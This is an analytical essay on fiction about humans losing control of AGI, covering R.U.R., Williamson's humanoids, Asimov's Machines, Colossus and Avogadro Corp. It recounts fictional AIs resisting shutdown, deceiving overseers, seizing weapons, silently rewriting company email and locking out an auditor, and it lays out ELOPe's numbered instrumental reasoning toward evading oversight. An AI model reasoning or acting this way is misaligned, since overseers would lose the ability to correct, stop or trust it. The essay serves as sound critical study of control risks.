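# Science fiction about losing control of artificial general intelligence

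## What these stories are about and where they came from

Science fiction about losing control of artificial general intelligence consists of novels, plays and short stories in which people build a machine that thinks at least as well as they do, then find they can no longer correct it or switch it off. The plot is older than the computer, and writers had worked out several of its main versions by 1950, five years before anyone coined the phrase "artificial intelligence". The trouble often starts when a machine does what someone asked of it, and few of the machines hate anyone.

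### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. It is often called "strong AI" in older fiction and philosophy. A chess program is not an AGI, however well it plays, but a program would be one if it could handle a hospital's rota, budget and legal letters and then learn to do the same job at a shipping firm. A superintelligence is an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

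Alignment means getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. Suppose the hospital's managers tell the program to reduce waiting times because they want patients to see a doctor sooner. If the program lowers the recorded waiting times by removing patients from the list, it is misaligned, because it is pursuing the instruction as written rather than what the managers wanted.

Control is the ability of people to watch, correct, restrict or switch off an AI, whatever its goals. The hospital has control if a manager can read what the program did overnight, put the patients back on the list and disconnect the program from the booking system. People lose control when they can no longer correct or stop the AI. This may happen at once, if the program locks the managers out, or in stages, as the clerks who knew how to do the bookings retire and other hospitals connect their own systems to the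 program. Eventually the off switch still works, but nobody can use it without closing every ward in the region.

Corrigibility is an AI's disposition to let the people in charge of it correct it, change it or shut it down, and not to deceive them. If an engineer says she will shut a program down on Friday to rewrite its goal, a corrigible program lets her and tells her about the backup copy she has forgotten.

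An instrumental goal, such as staying switched on or gaining resources, is one an AI pursues because it helps with almost any other goal. Even with no fear of death, a program meant to shorten hospital waiting lists could resist being shut down because it had worked out that it can't shorten them while it is off.

### Two problems and a race

Readers of this fiction easily confuse two problems, a machine with the wrong goal and people who have lost the means to correct it. Either can occur without the other. If the goal is wrong but the switch works, the harm to the hospital is temporary, because the managers notice, restore the list and rewrite the instruction. Without a switch, things go well only if the makers got the goal exactly right the first time and nobody ever has reason to change it.

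In the worst plots, a machine has the wrong goal and also stops people from correcting it. Instrumental goals connect the two problems. A machine that pursues the wrong goal and understands its own situation has a reason to take away the means of correction, because correction would replace that goal. A machine with a good goal could reason the same way. Corrigibility is an attempt to break the connection between having a goal and resisting correction, so that people can still fix a mistake in the goal.

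An AI race, in which states or companies compete to build or command the strongest AI first, makes both problems worse. Suppose two laboratories are each a year away from AGI, and each could spend six months checking its system. If both check, neither falls behind. If only one checks, the other builds AGI first and takes the market or, in the Cold War versions, the military advantage. So each laboratory does better in the race by skipping the checks, whatever its rival does, and the world ends up with two untested machines, although both laboratories might have preferred that both check. This argument holds only if winning with an untested machine counts as winning. A laboratory that expected its own machine to ruin it would have no reason to hurry. A race plot therefore depends heavily on what the characters believe about the danger and on who has an interest in believing that it is small.

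Pressure to act quickly weakens human control. A general who waits for his staff to confirm the machine's advice may lose to one who does not, so each side hands the machine one more decision, and taking it back would mean falling behind.

### From Butler to Gibson

The premise of these stories comes from Samuel Butler. In *Erewhon* (1872), which grew out of an article he published in 1863, the inhabitants of an imaginary country notice how fast machines have improved compared with living things, conclude that it would be safest to stop them early, and ban them. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, cited the book in 1951 when he said that people should at some stage expect machines to take control.

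Karel Čapek's Czech play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1920, English text 1923) added the revolt and the word "robot", from the Czech for forced labour. In the play, a factory on an island makes robots out of artificial living matter, not metal, and ships them by the thousand. In the first minutes the general manager, Harry Domin, dictates letters about orders of five thousand for New York and fifteen thousand for Hamburg. When a visitor, Helena Glory, guesses that the best worker in practical terms is the most honest and hard-working, Domin tells her it is the cheapest, "the one whose requirements are the smallest". The engineer who designed the robots left out everything that did not help with the work, including feelings.

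Ten years later, Dr. Gall, the head of the physiological department, has secretly changed the formula because Helena wanted the robots to be more like people. He has altered only a few hundred, but they are enough to lead a world revolt, since robots by then far outnumber human beings and have long served as soldiers. With the factory under siege, the managers wonder whether they should have made different robots for each nation, unable to understand one another. The robots kill everyone on earth except Alquist, the company's builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands. But the robots wear out in about twenty years at best, and Alquist can't reconstruct the formula for making more, which Helena has burned. The play ends with two humanised robots who have fallen in love and will start the race again.

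Strikingly, the people in Čapek's *R.U.R.* give up any means of stopping the robots before anyone fires a shot. They do so over years in which the robots do the work and carry the weapons but want nothing at all. Gall then changes the formula, which gives the robots a motive, and tells nobody. Čapek might have found this reading too focused on the machines. When George Bernard Shaw, G. K. Chesterton and others discussed the play in London, he replied that he "was much more interested in men than in Robots", as quoted in the online guide *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*.

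Jack Williamson, an American who had written for the science fiction magazines since 1928, imagined robots taking control without a revolt. In "With Folded Hands ..." (1947), a salesman named Underhill, who deals in simple household robots, finds that a competitor has opened in his small town. It is run by small, black, very capable robots who call themselves humanoids and follow a Prime Directive "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". Their services are free. They soon become the police officers and bank tellers, and Underhill is put out of business. To guard people from harm, the humanoids then forbid anything that might hurt a person, scrutinise everything else, and make people who object happy by operating on their brains.

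Underhill's lodger, an old man named Sledge, turns out to be the inventor of the humanoids. His earlier discoveries had led to a war that destroyed his planet, and he built the humanoids to protect people from themselves. He designed them so that no general or dictator could turn them to his own use. But preventing misuse also prevented anyone from correcting them, including Sledge himself when he sees what "guard men from harm" means in practice. He and Underhill aim a beam at the distant planet from which the humanoids operate, but it fails. The humanoids take Sledge away for surgery, and he comes back cheerful, with no memory of having invented anything. Underhill rides home with his hands folded, because there is nothing left for him to do.

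Williamson told Larry McCaffery, in *An Interview with Jack Williamson* (1991), that he wrote the story just after the Second World War, in the shadow of the atomic bomb, and that the theme in his notes was a perfect machine that would prove "perfectly destructive". He later recognized a second source in his first three years, which he spent on a remote ranch in Mexico. His mother, afraid of scorpions and mountain lions, kept him too long in a crib, and he felt smothered by people he loved and so could not hate. That feeling may be why some readers find the humanoids more disturbing than an army of killers.

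The novel that followed, *The Humanoids* (1949), begins during an arms race. Clay Forester, a government physicist, is working on a secret weapon against a hostile group of planets when the humanoids arrive and shut down his project as too dangerous. They ban tobacco, alcohol and cars with human drivers. When his wife complains of boredom, the humanoids give her a drug that wipes her memory and leaves her content. Forester joins a band of rebels with psychic powers, but he fails to change the Prime Directive at its source and is brainwashed. He wakes thirty years later, unable to see why he resisted.

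Williamson meant this as a tragedy told from its victims' point of view, but that did not come across. He recalled to McCaffery that perhaps fifty newspapers reviewed the book and that no two reviewers read the ending the same way. Decades later, Kirkus Reviews judged that *The Humanoids* puts "a more hopeful complexion on matters" than the original story. Williamson considered the ambiguity a failure, but it accurately reflects a real difficulty. If a machine can change what people approve of, their approval is no longer evidence that its goal was good, and a reader who hears only from satisfied characters cannot tell whether the machine produced their satisfaction. The writer Frederik Pohl, a friend of Williamson's, reported that Marvin Minsky, founder of the AI laboratory at MIT, thought the book was the best nontechnical description yet written of how real artificial intelligence was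 likely to operate.

Isaac Asimov designed his robots so that the events of *R.U.R.* could not happen, building in three laws that he set out in 1942. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm; it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law; and it must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the first two. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), machines that follow these laws run an economy. The story is set in 2052, when these supercomputers, known as the Machines, have abolished famine and unemployment but seem to be starting to glitch (Deseret News, 2026).

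The glitches are small. Steel is in oversupply, a canal in Mexico is two months late, and production at a mercury mine in Spain has fallen. Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, tours the four regions, each with its own Machine, and four officials tell him there is nothing to worry about. One cheerfully calls his job a sinecure, since the Machine does all the work. Another insists that his region could manage without its Machine.

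Byerley then concludes by elimination that somebody must be ignoring the Machines' advice. The experts say the Machines cannot be in error, and nobody can feed them false data because they reject any figure that does not fit the rest of their data. He suspects the Society for Humanity, a group of powerful men who dislike the Machines and whose members keep turning up wherever things go wrong. He plans to outlaw it.

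Susan Calvin, the robot psychologist of many Asimov stories, tells Byerley that he has it backwards. If an executive disobeys a Machine, the Machine includes his disobedience in its data for the next problem. It can then estimate how far and in which direction he will stray, and bias its answer so that his disobedience leads to the right result. The errors must therefore be deliberate. Since the Machines work for all people at once, their first law now forbids harm to humanity as a whole. The loss of the Machines is the most likely harm to humanity, so they protect themselves first, by easing their opponents out of positions of influence as gently as possible. One man, for example, loses his factory and finds a lesser job in another. When Byerley asked a Machine about the problem, it answered that the matter "admits of no explanation", which Calvin takes as a refusal to explain. Byerley finds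 this horrible, but Calvin thinks it may be wonderful, because people never controlled their own future and the Machines now control it competently.

Asimov's story describes an instrumental goal in nearly its modern form, decades before researchers took up the idea, and a loss of control in which hardly anyone comes to harm. Asimov leaves the reader inclined to trust the Machines, but the story contains less evidence for doing so than Calvin's confidence suggests. She admits that she is guessing from a lifetime's experience with robots. The critics' setbacks and the Machines' refusal to explain would look the same if the Machines were protecting themselves for some other purpose, and by the end nobody in the story can check what their purpose is.

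In William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), an AI that is not free to act as it likes recruits people to free it. A generation earlier, Williamson's humanoids and Asimov's Machines had needed no such help, because people had already put them in charge of the world. Gibson's version matters to anyone who hopes to contain a dangerous machine, because the containment must also stop people outside from letting it out.

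### Who writes these books now

Some current authors are close to AI safety research. One is Karl Olsberg, the pen name of a German novelist who has written more than fifty books. His first, *Das System* (2007), was a national bestseller about an AI out of control, though he admits he had no idea at the time how that could really happen. He later took part in AI Safety Camp, where newcomers work on safety research, and came away expecting AGI much sooner. When he announced his novel *VIRTUA* in early 2023, he called it probably his most realistic book about AI. He also planned to lead a project at the next camp to write realistic, detailed stories of failure.

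The novel follows Daniel, a psychologist who takes a job in Berlin with Mental Systems, a technology company in a global race to build the first AGI. Its AI, Virtua, seems to be ahead. Then a hacker attack appears to destroy years of research, the head of the safety team disappears, and Daniel sets out to discover why. One early reader praised the way the race leads the project's head to cut safety a little at a time, but also noticed a plot hole. Virtua, using the name Juna, manipulates the emotions of a man called Jerry before the company has launched her, when she should have had no contact with the outside world. Olsberg admitted that he had not thought this through and promised to fix it. The gap matters because a safety team would want to know how a confined AI could contact the outside world.

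Readers also complained that the book's most sensible characters call alignment unsolvable. Olsberg replied that the novel is a warning, not a prediction, and that his characters' opinions aren't necessarily his own. But he is deeply sceptical that anyone can prove an uncontrollable AI to be beneficial. He thinks that, at least in the short term, not building one is much easier than solving alignment first, so in effect he puts control ahead of alignment.

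Other authors have come from research, or have written scenario forecasts instead of novels. A scenario forecast is a dated story of future events, offered as a serious guess about what may happen. Five works cover most of the genre, and humans lose control in a different way in each. In D. F. Jones's *Colossus* (1966), governments deliberately give a computer command of their nuclear weapons, and it joins forces with its counterpart on the other side. In William Hertling's *Avogadro Corp* (2011), nobody sets out to build an AGI, but an email program starts protecting its own budget. *Red Heart* (2025), a spy thriller by the alignment researcher Max Harms, puts an obedient AI in a secret Chinese laboratory and explores what can still go wrong when a machine does as its makers say. *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and other forecasters, is a scenario forecast with two endings, in which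 companies under pressure from a race hand AI research itself over to AIs. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a non-fiction book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, interrupts its argument with the story of Sable, an AI whose training has left it with goals that nobody chose.

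## Colossus (1966): two defence computers join forces

In D. F. Jones's *Colossus*, a government gives up command of its nuclear weapons in the opening pages and learns over the rest of the book what else it has given up. This was the first novel by Jones, a British writer who had been a naval commander in the Second World War, according to Hachette Australia, one of his publishers. The book's superpowers are the Soviet Union and the United States of North America (USNA). The date of the story is uncertain. A hint about the Tunguska explosion of 1908 puts it in the 1990s, but *The Colossus Trilogy by D. F. Jones* (Dellinger, 2019) places it in the second half of the twenty-second century, and the sequels are also set in that century.

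### The handover

Charles Forbin, a cyberneticist, leads the team that has spent ten years building Colossus. The computer sits inside the Rocky Mountains, takes in more information than any staff could read, and can respond to a nuclear attack without human approval. The day after Forbin reports that it is ready, the President tells the world that Colossus now commands the country's defences and that he is cutting the armed forces by more than two-thirds.

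The case for handing defence to Colossus is mostly about temperament. Colossus "shows no fear, no hate, no envy", in a passage that Mark Yon quotes in SFFWorld's *Colossus by D. F. Jones*, and it "cannot act at all as long as there is no threat". A president can panic, lose his temper or misread a report. A country that spends less on soldiers can also spend more on welfare.

The President could still take advice from Colossus and keep the launch order for himself, run the machine for a year alongside the old chain of command, or leave a few officials with a way to shut it down. But he is glad to be rid of the burden, and any way in for the owners would also be a way in for an enemy. So no human being can touch Colossus, let alone turn it off, as Kirkus Reviews (1967) put it. Forbin voices doubts about giving a machine absolute military power, but he still hands Colossus over. Before the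 handover, a colleague suggests forbidding scientists to read *Frankenstein*, and Forbin answers that everybody else ought to have to read it.

An irrevocable handover is useful to a novelist because readers of stories about dangerous machines keep asking why nobody switches the machine off, and most authors have to keep inventing reasons. Jones answers the question once, at the start, so his characters can be as clever as he likes and still fail to regain control.

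### Guardian and the link

Colossus soon reports that the Soviet Union has a machine like itself. The Soviets then reveal Guardian, their own central defence computer. Because both sides built in secret, they never had the chance to negotiate over whether either machine should be built. The race also makes Colossus harder to shut down. Even if the USNA could switch it off, it would have to do so while facing Guardian, and it has just promised to disband most of its army.

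Colossus asks for a direct line to Guardian, and Guardian asks its makers for the same thing. Hachette Australia's plot summary stresses that Colossus asked, which worries Forbin because the computer he built should not be able to ask for anything.

Refusing the link is the last choice the humans could make without being punished, since neither machine has yet threatened anyone. Forbin agrees because the request looks like part of the job, as a defence computer would naturally want to know about the other side's. That is a sensible guess about the motive, but it doesn't explain the more worrying fact that a machine designed to react has started to take the initiative.

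The two computers begin with mathematics and are soon exchanging scientific theories no human has thought of, faster than either side can follow. This contradicts Speculiction's *Review of Colossus by D.F. Jones* (2026), which credits Jones with seeing that an AI can only correlate what people already know. The President and the Chairman of the Soviet Communist Party now agree to cut the line. They most fear a leak of military secrets, the danger the Cold War has trained them to look for.

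Both machines demand that the line be restored. When the leaders refuse, Colossus launches a missile at the Soviet Union and Guardian launches one at Texas, and neither will shoot anything down until the line is open again. If the leaders held out, they would lose both targets and have no way to respond to the next pair of missiles, because the machines control all the weapons they would need. The leaders give in, and the computers destroy the missiles in flight, but the explosions still kill thousands of people.

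Guardian attacks Colossus's own country, so Colossus only has to withhold the defence it was built to provide. Each government gave its machine the power to destroy the other country, and together the two machines can hold both countries hostage.

### Why the rivals become allies

Colossus and Guardian were built by rival states, but neither machine seems to share the rivalry. Each has the job of keeping its country safe from attack, and the main threat to each country is the arsenal the other machine commands. Two governments in that position arm themselves because neither can check what the other intends. The machines may be able to check, because they can exchange everything they know faster than any spy or diplomat could. If so, the easiest way for both to do their jobs is to run the two arsenals together.

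This account is a reconstruction, because the exchange is too fast for the human characters to read and the reader learns no more than they do. It depends on the machines' goals being compatible. Both machines can achieve the goal of preventing an attack, and only the people who wanted to stay in charge lose out. If the governments had told their machines to win the Cold War, a deal would have been harder to find, although two machines that both expected to lose a nuclear war might still have preferred one.

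Our AI might protect us from theirs, and that is an easy hope to hold during a race. But anyone who relies on it has to explain why each AI would find its owners a better partner than the other AI. In Jones's novel, the owners are slow and divided, and they have just tried to cut the line between the two computers.

### Forbin under watch

The humans still have one physical advantage because they service the missiles. Forbin and Academician Kupri, who built Guardian and shares Forbin's fears, agree to disable the warheads on both sides gradually during routine maintenance.

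Meanwhile the machines take away the means to carry out a plan. They tap the hotline between Moscow and Washington, so the two governments can no longer talk in private. The machines also turn both arsenals on the rest of the world. Colossus's cameras and microphones follow Forbin everywhere. Dellinger describes Forbin as being under virtual house arrest while also having to act as the machine's spokesman.

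The machines also decide that Kupri and other Guardian scientists are redundant and order their deaths. Guardian cannot carry out the order itself, so Soviet agents execute and behead Kupri for "anti-machine activities". His death removes one of the few people who understood how Guardian worked. People could refuse such orders, but everyone who obeys has a good reason, because the alternative is a missile. Each act of obedience makes it harder for the next person to refuse.

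Forbin finds one gap in the surveillance. He tells Colossus that human beings need sex at regular intervals, and privacy for it. The computer can't judge the claim, so it allows visits from his colleague Cleo Markham, who carries messages between him and the plotters, led by the mathematician Blake. Hertling (2013), who wrote *Avogadro Corp*, found this hard to take because Jones demotes a female scientist to assistant and sends her to bed with the hero just so that two people can pass notes. The scheme works better as plotting about control, because Colossus is far cleverer than Forbin in almost every way, yet he deceives it on a subject where he has direct experience and it has none. However, the visits only let the plotters communicate, and they still need a way to disarm Colossus.

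### The sabotage and the settlement

The plotters work slowly because a sudden halt or surge in maintenance would give them away, but this means they must keep the plan secret for a long time. If each attempt to tamper with a warhead independently had a 99 per cent chance of escaping notice, the chance that Colossus had noticed none of them would be about 37 per cent after 100 warheads and below 1 per cent after 500. The plotters must disable nearly all the warheads, because Colossus could still destroy fifty cities with fifty working missiles.

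By now Colossus has announced to the world that it is in control, and has ordered Forbin to build an even more advanced computer on the Isle of Wight, whose residents must leave. Forbin is arguing with it about its plans for improving humanity when he learns of a nuclear explosion at a USNA missile silo. Colossus has found a tampered warhead and set it off. It then destroys Los Angeles with a Soviet missile as punishment.

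Forbin asks the machine to kill him. Instead, it tells him that he will in time come to "respect and love" it, and that other people will too. He says "Never!", but the book's last word is "Never?"

The novel ends with no rescue, and the governments have nothing left to try. Speculiction at first thought this was hardly an ending, then decided that Jones had taken his idea to its logical conclusion. The second reaction seems right, because the handover in the first chapter would not have been irrevocable if the humans had found a way to win in the last. By the end, the machine holds what Hertling called "all the cards", including superior intelligence and total surveillance.

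### An order to prevent war

The novel's alignment problem is that a machine ordered to prevent war can do so by ruling everyone who might start one. In the film, according to the science fiction magazine Strange Horizons, Colossus announces that it was built to prevent war and has now done so. The magazine explains that because humans start wars, a machine that has to guarantee peace must control humans. In Williamson's "With Folded Hands ..." (1947), the instruction to "guard men from harm" had already led to the same result.

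Things go wrong because the makers told the machine to prevent war but left the method to it. They expected it to use deterrence, the method they had always relied on themselves. But deterrence only works while the other side stays rational and well informed, and a machine looking for the most reliable method would prefer one that doesn't depend on what any government decides.

The safety condition fails in much the same way. Colossus can't act "as long as there is no threat", but it decides for itself what counts as a threat. After the first missiles, somebody always wants to disconnect it, so if it counts an attempt to do so as a threat to its mission, it is free to act at any time.

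Destroying Los Angeles seems to contradict Colossus's order to prevent war. The machine might reason that losing one city is better than an eventual full nuclear exchange, or it might no longer be following the order at all. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Colossus, the Forbin Project* takes the second view of the film's machine, which in its account "develops ambitions of its own" and ignores all commands. The two explanations call for different safeguards. If Colossus is obeying its order too literally, Forbin should have written a better order, with a limit on the means and a duty to accept correction. If its goals have changed since he switched it on, the wording would have made no difference, and only a working off switch could have helped. Jones gives the reader very little evidence for choosing between the two explanations.

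### Was it reasonable to seal the machine?

In his SFFWorld review, Yon complains that the people in the book are too trusting. He thinks a modern government would insist on years of testing and numerous safeguards. The novel leaves these out because they would make Colossus vulnerable, a reason he calls "plausible, but not great".

Sealing the machine makes strategic sense, because a deterrent works by convincing an enemy that retaliation is certain. If the machine has an off switch, an enemy planning a first strike can bribe, blackmail or kill the people who hold it, or gamble that they will switch the machine off themselves when the attack comes. Sealing the machine removes these options. Jones's plot lends this argument some support, since Jack Fisher, a duty chief in the Colossus Programming Office, is a Soviet spy who would have been close to any switch kept there.

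A defender of Colossus could add that human control of nuclear weapons was dangerous too. Every year that frightened people command these weapons carries some chance of a war by mistake, which would kill far more people than died in Texas, the Soviet Union and Los Angeles. This is a serious argument, but it only works for someone who knew in advance that Colossus would stop at one city.

Sealing the machine makes sense only if the chance of an enemy getting hold of the switch, multiplied by the harm of losing the deterrent, is greater than the chance of a serious fault, multiplied by the harm of a fault that nobody can correct. If the two harms are about equal, the government has to trust the first version of an untried machine more than it trusts its own guards and locks, and Forbin, who knew the machine best, did not trust it that much.

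An irrevocable design also prevents its owners from acting on what they learn later. When Colossus asks for a link to Guardian, Forbin discovers that it can do things he never planned, and his estimate of the second risk should rise sharply. But the President cannot act on this discovery, because Colossus has no off switch.

The government could have chosen a design in between, such as dividing the power to shut Colossus down among five people in five cities, with a month's delay before the order took effect. An enemy would then have five targets, but would have to reach all of them, and the delay would give the country time to notice. The government could also have sealed a much simpler device. The USNA used deterrence to justify sealing Colossus, but certain retaliation needs only a device that recognises an attack and fires, not a mind that can produce new science. Deterrence is a good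 argument for sealing the simpler device, which engineers can test fairly thoroughly beforehand.

### The film and the sequels

Joseph Sargent's film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) keeps the outline of the novel's plot but changes several steps. The President approves the link partly because he hopes to find out what the Soviet machine can do. When the leaders cut the link, Colossus intercepts the missile heading for Texas, but the American missile gets through and destroys a Soviet oil field and a nearby town. Both governments lie to the public. The Americans say a test missile went off course and destroyed itself, and the Soviets blame a meteorite. The humans therefore also lose the chance to tell everyone what has happened while there may still be time to act, a loss the novel makes less of.

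In the film, programmers try to overload Colossus with a doctored test program, and it has them shot outside their workplace. Crews also begin replacing the missiles' detonation triggers with fakes, which the governments expect to take three years. When Colossus orders the governments to re-aim their missiles at countries it doesn't yet control, the plotters celebrate, because the work gives them cover to go faster. But Colossus has been watching throughout, and it detonates two missiles, one in each country, though Los Angeles survives. The new computer is to be built on Crete, whose half a million inhabitants must be removed, and Forbin's last word is an unqualified "Never!" The film *WarGames* (1983), which worried President Reagan, also gave a computer control of the missiles.

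The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction contrasts the film's emotionless, arrogant computer with HAL, the neurotic computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). The contrast also holds for the novel. Because Colossus has no breakdown and bears no grudge, it is harder to dismiss as a machine that went wrong.

Jones wrote two sequels, though The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Jones, D F* describes the first book as the best of the three. *The Fall of Colossus* (1974) opens five years later, when the machine's prediction has largely come true. In an extract in BingeBooks' *The Fall of Colossus*, Colossus has abolished war and famine and used the labour of the old armies for reconstruction. It has wiped out one or two centres of resistance with nuclear missiles, and most people approved. A group called the Sect worships it. Colossus also experiments on people to learn about emotion. One experiment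 tests whether an artist will give his life to save the *Mona Lisa*, and he does.

Cleo, now Forbin's wife, and Blake lead a secret resistance, with help by radio from Mars. The Martians say they fear Colossus will extend its rule to them. Forbin joins after Colossus imprisons Cleo, and the rebels follow the Martian instructions and strip Colossus of its memory. They learn only afterwards that it had foreseen an attack from Mars and was preparing for it. In *Colossus and the Crab* (1977), the Martians arrive and demand half of the world's oxygen, which would kill a quarter of the population. Blake's group works in secret to switch Colossus back on, and Forbin dies destroying the machinery that collects the oxygen. Colossus then negotiates a slower transfer that people can tolerate, and it remains humanity's guardian until people learn to guard themselves.

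The sequels add a second way to lose control, though the Martians make them easy to laugh at. People can't switch the machine off in the first book, but they manage it in the second and find that they have no other defence, because they have let a computer do the work for years. The plot also favours Colossus. An invasion arrives just in time to prove that it was right to prepare for one, so the reader never has to judge its rule without that threat.

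### What Jones leaves out

The largest gap in *Colossus* is how the machine got its abilities and goals. Forbin's team feeds it information, and it starts to think for itself soon after they switch it on. Jones doesn't show anyone specifying its goals or testing whether it has them, and Forbin's years of building it don't prepare him for the result. In the film he can only suggest that Colossus "may be built better than we thought". Hertling, who knows the technology, calls it unrealistic by the standards of both 1966 and his own day. Jones therefore handles the consequences of ceding control to such a machine well, but barely addresses how likely such a machine is.

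Yon also notes that Jones says little about China, Japan, India or Europe, although both arsenals end up pointing at them, and doubts that the world's powers would accept rule by a machine. In the novel, they have no choice. That may be true of governments, but Jones doesn't explain how a computer that depends on human labour would handle millions of people who stopped working.

The novel's oddest omission is an explanation of why Guardian, the Soviet computer, is so much like Colossus. Two teams work in secret on opposite sides of the world, yet their machines make the same unexpected leap at almost the same time and then seek the same thing. Perhaps any machine this capable would, since more knowledge and a powerful ally are useful for almost any goal. Or perhaps the Soviet spy in Forbin's office helped make the designs alike. That explanation would be less interesting, because cooperation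 between near copies tells us little about what two truly different rivals would do.

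## Avogadro Corp (2011): an email program protects its own budget

William Hertling, who found the technology in *Colossus* unrealistic, had already written his own novel about an AI takeover, *Avogadro Corp*, which begins with a dispute over servers. Its characters do not set out to create an AI, as Wayland (2012) notes, and no president gives the AI control of missiles, as one does in *Colossus*. For years Hertling had a corporate job in which all his colleagues worked elsewhere. He dealt with them daily by email and weekly by phone, and many decisions reached him by email. The novel's plot depends on what a program could do to such a company if it could rewrite employees' email.

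### The all-nighter

Avogadro is a search and email company closely modelled on Google. Warwick's *A cautionary tale about artificial intelligence* likens its co-founder Sean Leonov, the son of Russian immigrants, to Google's Sergey Brin. Leonov has hired the developer David Ryan to build ELOPe, the Email Language Optimization Project. ELOPe studies a recipient's past correspondence and suggests wording that is more likely to get the sender what they want. According to the review site Fourmilab, it works in the pilot test even on project members who know the program has improved the text they are reading.

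ELOPe also uses far too much computing power. Gary Mitchell, who runs the division, needs spare capacity to keep the company's email working, and he tells Ryan to cut the load or lose the servers. Ryan can't make the program faster, so he uses ELOPe, which is good at persuasion, to influence the people who allocate servers. In one night he changes the code so that ELOPe can read all the company's internal email and silently alter it, with the goal of defending and advancing the ELOPe project. Hertling calls this a "hidden directive" in his synopsis.

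Until that night, ELOPe made suggestions and the person writing the email accepted or ignored them. Ryan removes that person from the process and replaces the many small aims of ELOPe's users with a single aim that never expires.

### Servers, staff and guards

ELOPe soon has 5,000 servers that used to belong to other divisions. Contractors arrive to do upgrades during the company's two-week holiday shutdown, when few employees are there to ask who hired them.

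In a post about the book's technology, Hertling explains how faked emails can get a made-up decision accepted. In his example, a manager is about to go on holiday. ELOPe writes to a colleague in the manager's name, describes the decision, and asks the colleague to handle any questions. Everyone else gets a message announcing the decision and naming the colleague as the person to ask. While the manager is away, people's questions go to a colleague who believes the decision is real.

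ELOPe uses the same means to get programmers to connect it to more of the company's systems, so that it can read private chats and listen to phone calls. Howitt (2019), in *Cyber Canon Book Review*, says that most security professionals have come across all of its techniques in their careers. The techniques are forms of social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access or help. ELOPe brings in revenue to pay for its growth, and it uses fake press releases to manipulate other companies and even countries. People who look too closely can't log in or end up following false leads.

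ELOPe also orders upgrades to the company's data centres on offshore barges and has armed robots guard them. Hertling took the barges from a patent application that Google filed in 2007, and modelled the robots on the Talon, a real armed robot that runs on tracks. Pirates are a threat to barges at sea, so an order for armed guards need not look strange. Wired's review, *Avogadro Corp* (2012), still calls the program's route to weapons "almost too easy".

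The office scenes are convincing because a large company gives orders like these every week. The plot is less believable outside the office. One Goodreads reader objects that the plot only works if chief executives and world leaders never speak in person or by phone. Another can't believe that Western governments would move their email to Avogadro within a couple of weeks. Some Google employees told Hertling that even the office scenes would not work at Google, where people sit close together and settle much more in person.

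### Discovery and the failed shutdown

Ryan's team is delighted at first, because it is getting what it wanted. Gene Keyes, an internal auditor who distrusts computers, finds the evidence. He works from printouts because "paper doesn't change", and he finds one discrepancy after another while alone in the building during the holiday. ELOPe can't edit a printout, but the printout will still be wrong if the figures were already false when it was made.

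Once management accepts the evidence, the company tries to remove ELOPe, but it blocks the attempts. The fight escalates to mercenaries, bombs and sinking ships, and ELOPe survives. By then it is running on servers all over the world. The heroes spend chapters following ELOPe's money, but a Goodreads reader complains that they miss one large, peculiar and crucial purchase near the end. That purchase may be what saves ELOPe.

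A customer review on Desertcart's *Avogadro Corp* page points out that nobody tries to revoke the original command. By the time of the bombs, this would probably have failed, because a program told to defend the project could have treated a change to that instruction as an attack on it. Revoking the command would have been much easier in the first days, but only Ryan knew about it then, and he had little reason to revoke it because it was getting him his servers.

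The book ends well for nearly everyone. Readers report that within a year ELOPe has brought peace, stability and excellent healthcare. According to the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies, an American think tank, the program concludes that a symbiotic relationship with humans is the best way to ensure its own success. In the sequel, *A.I. Apocalypse* (2012), set ten years later, ELOPe is still running in secret. Ryan's old colleague Mike Williams heads the company that houses it, and Avogadro's chief executive has become president of the United States, "doubtless with the help of ELOPe", according to Fourmilab.

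### From one instruction to a private navy

The plot is a good worked example of instrumental goals. Each step follows from the one before:

1. Ryan tells ELOPe to keep its project alive. Mitchell is about to end the project because it uses too many servers, so ELOPe needs servers of its own.
2. Managers decide who gets servers, so ELOPe needs managers to say yes, and it can alter what they read.
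3. Its emails work better the more it knows about the people who read them. It therefore needs their chats and phone calls, and programmers to connect it to both.
4. All that reading takes more computing power, which costs money, so it needs revenue.
5. Anyone who notices might have the project stopped, so it needs to lock such people out or keep them busy.
6. If they notice anyway, they will go after the machines, so it needs machines in many places, with guards.
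7. People still supply the electricity and the spare parts, so in the long run it does best if they have a reason to keep it.

Ryan supplied only the first sentence of this list. Most of the rest would have been the same if he had told ELOPe to sell umbrellas, because it would still have needed computers, money and managers who left it alone. Philosophers use the term "instrumental convergence" for this tendency of very different goals to lead to the same means.

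Comparing probabilities is enough to lead ELOPe to each step. Suppose it scores each plan by the chance that the project will still exist in a month. That chance is 10 per cent without new servers and 80 per cent with them. If an altered email has an even chance of getting the servers, sending it raises the project's chances to 45 per cent (half of 80 plus half of 10), so ELOPe sends it. Later, an auditor has a 30 per cent chance of getting the project closed. Locking his account would cut that to 5 per cent, so the same comparison favours locking him out.

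Neither calculation includes a fear of death or a dislike of auditors. Similarly, a chess program protects its queen because it wins more often from positions in which it still has one. Fourmilab's answer to whether ELOPe has become conscious is "Who knows?", and the plot would work the same way in either case. ELOPe is dangerous because its calculation also leaves out the auditor's interests and the company's rules.

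The seventh step makes the happy ending less reassuring. If ELOPe treats people well because that is the best way to secure its own success, its kindness depends on their remaining useful or dangerous to it. As with Asimov's Machines, we can't tell its motive from good results alone.

Resistance to shutdown is most interesting when nobody asked for it, which makes the novel a less pure example than it looks. Ryan came close to ordering ELOPe to protect itself, so its survival is almost part of the assignment, and only its methods of surviving are instrumental. He also worded the instruction badly. He presumably used "the project" to mean his team and the product they hoped to launch, but ELOPe defends the running software, even against the team. The instruction also doesn't limit the methods ELOPe can use or protect Ryan himself from them.

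### The step that Hertling skips

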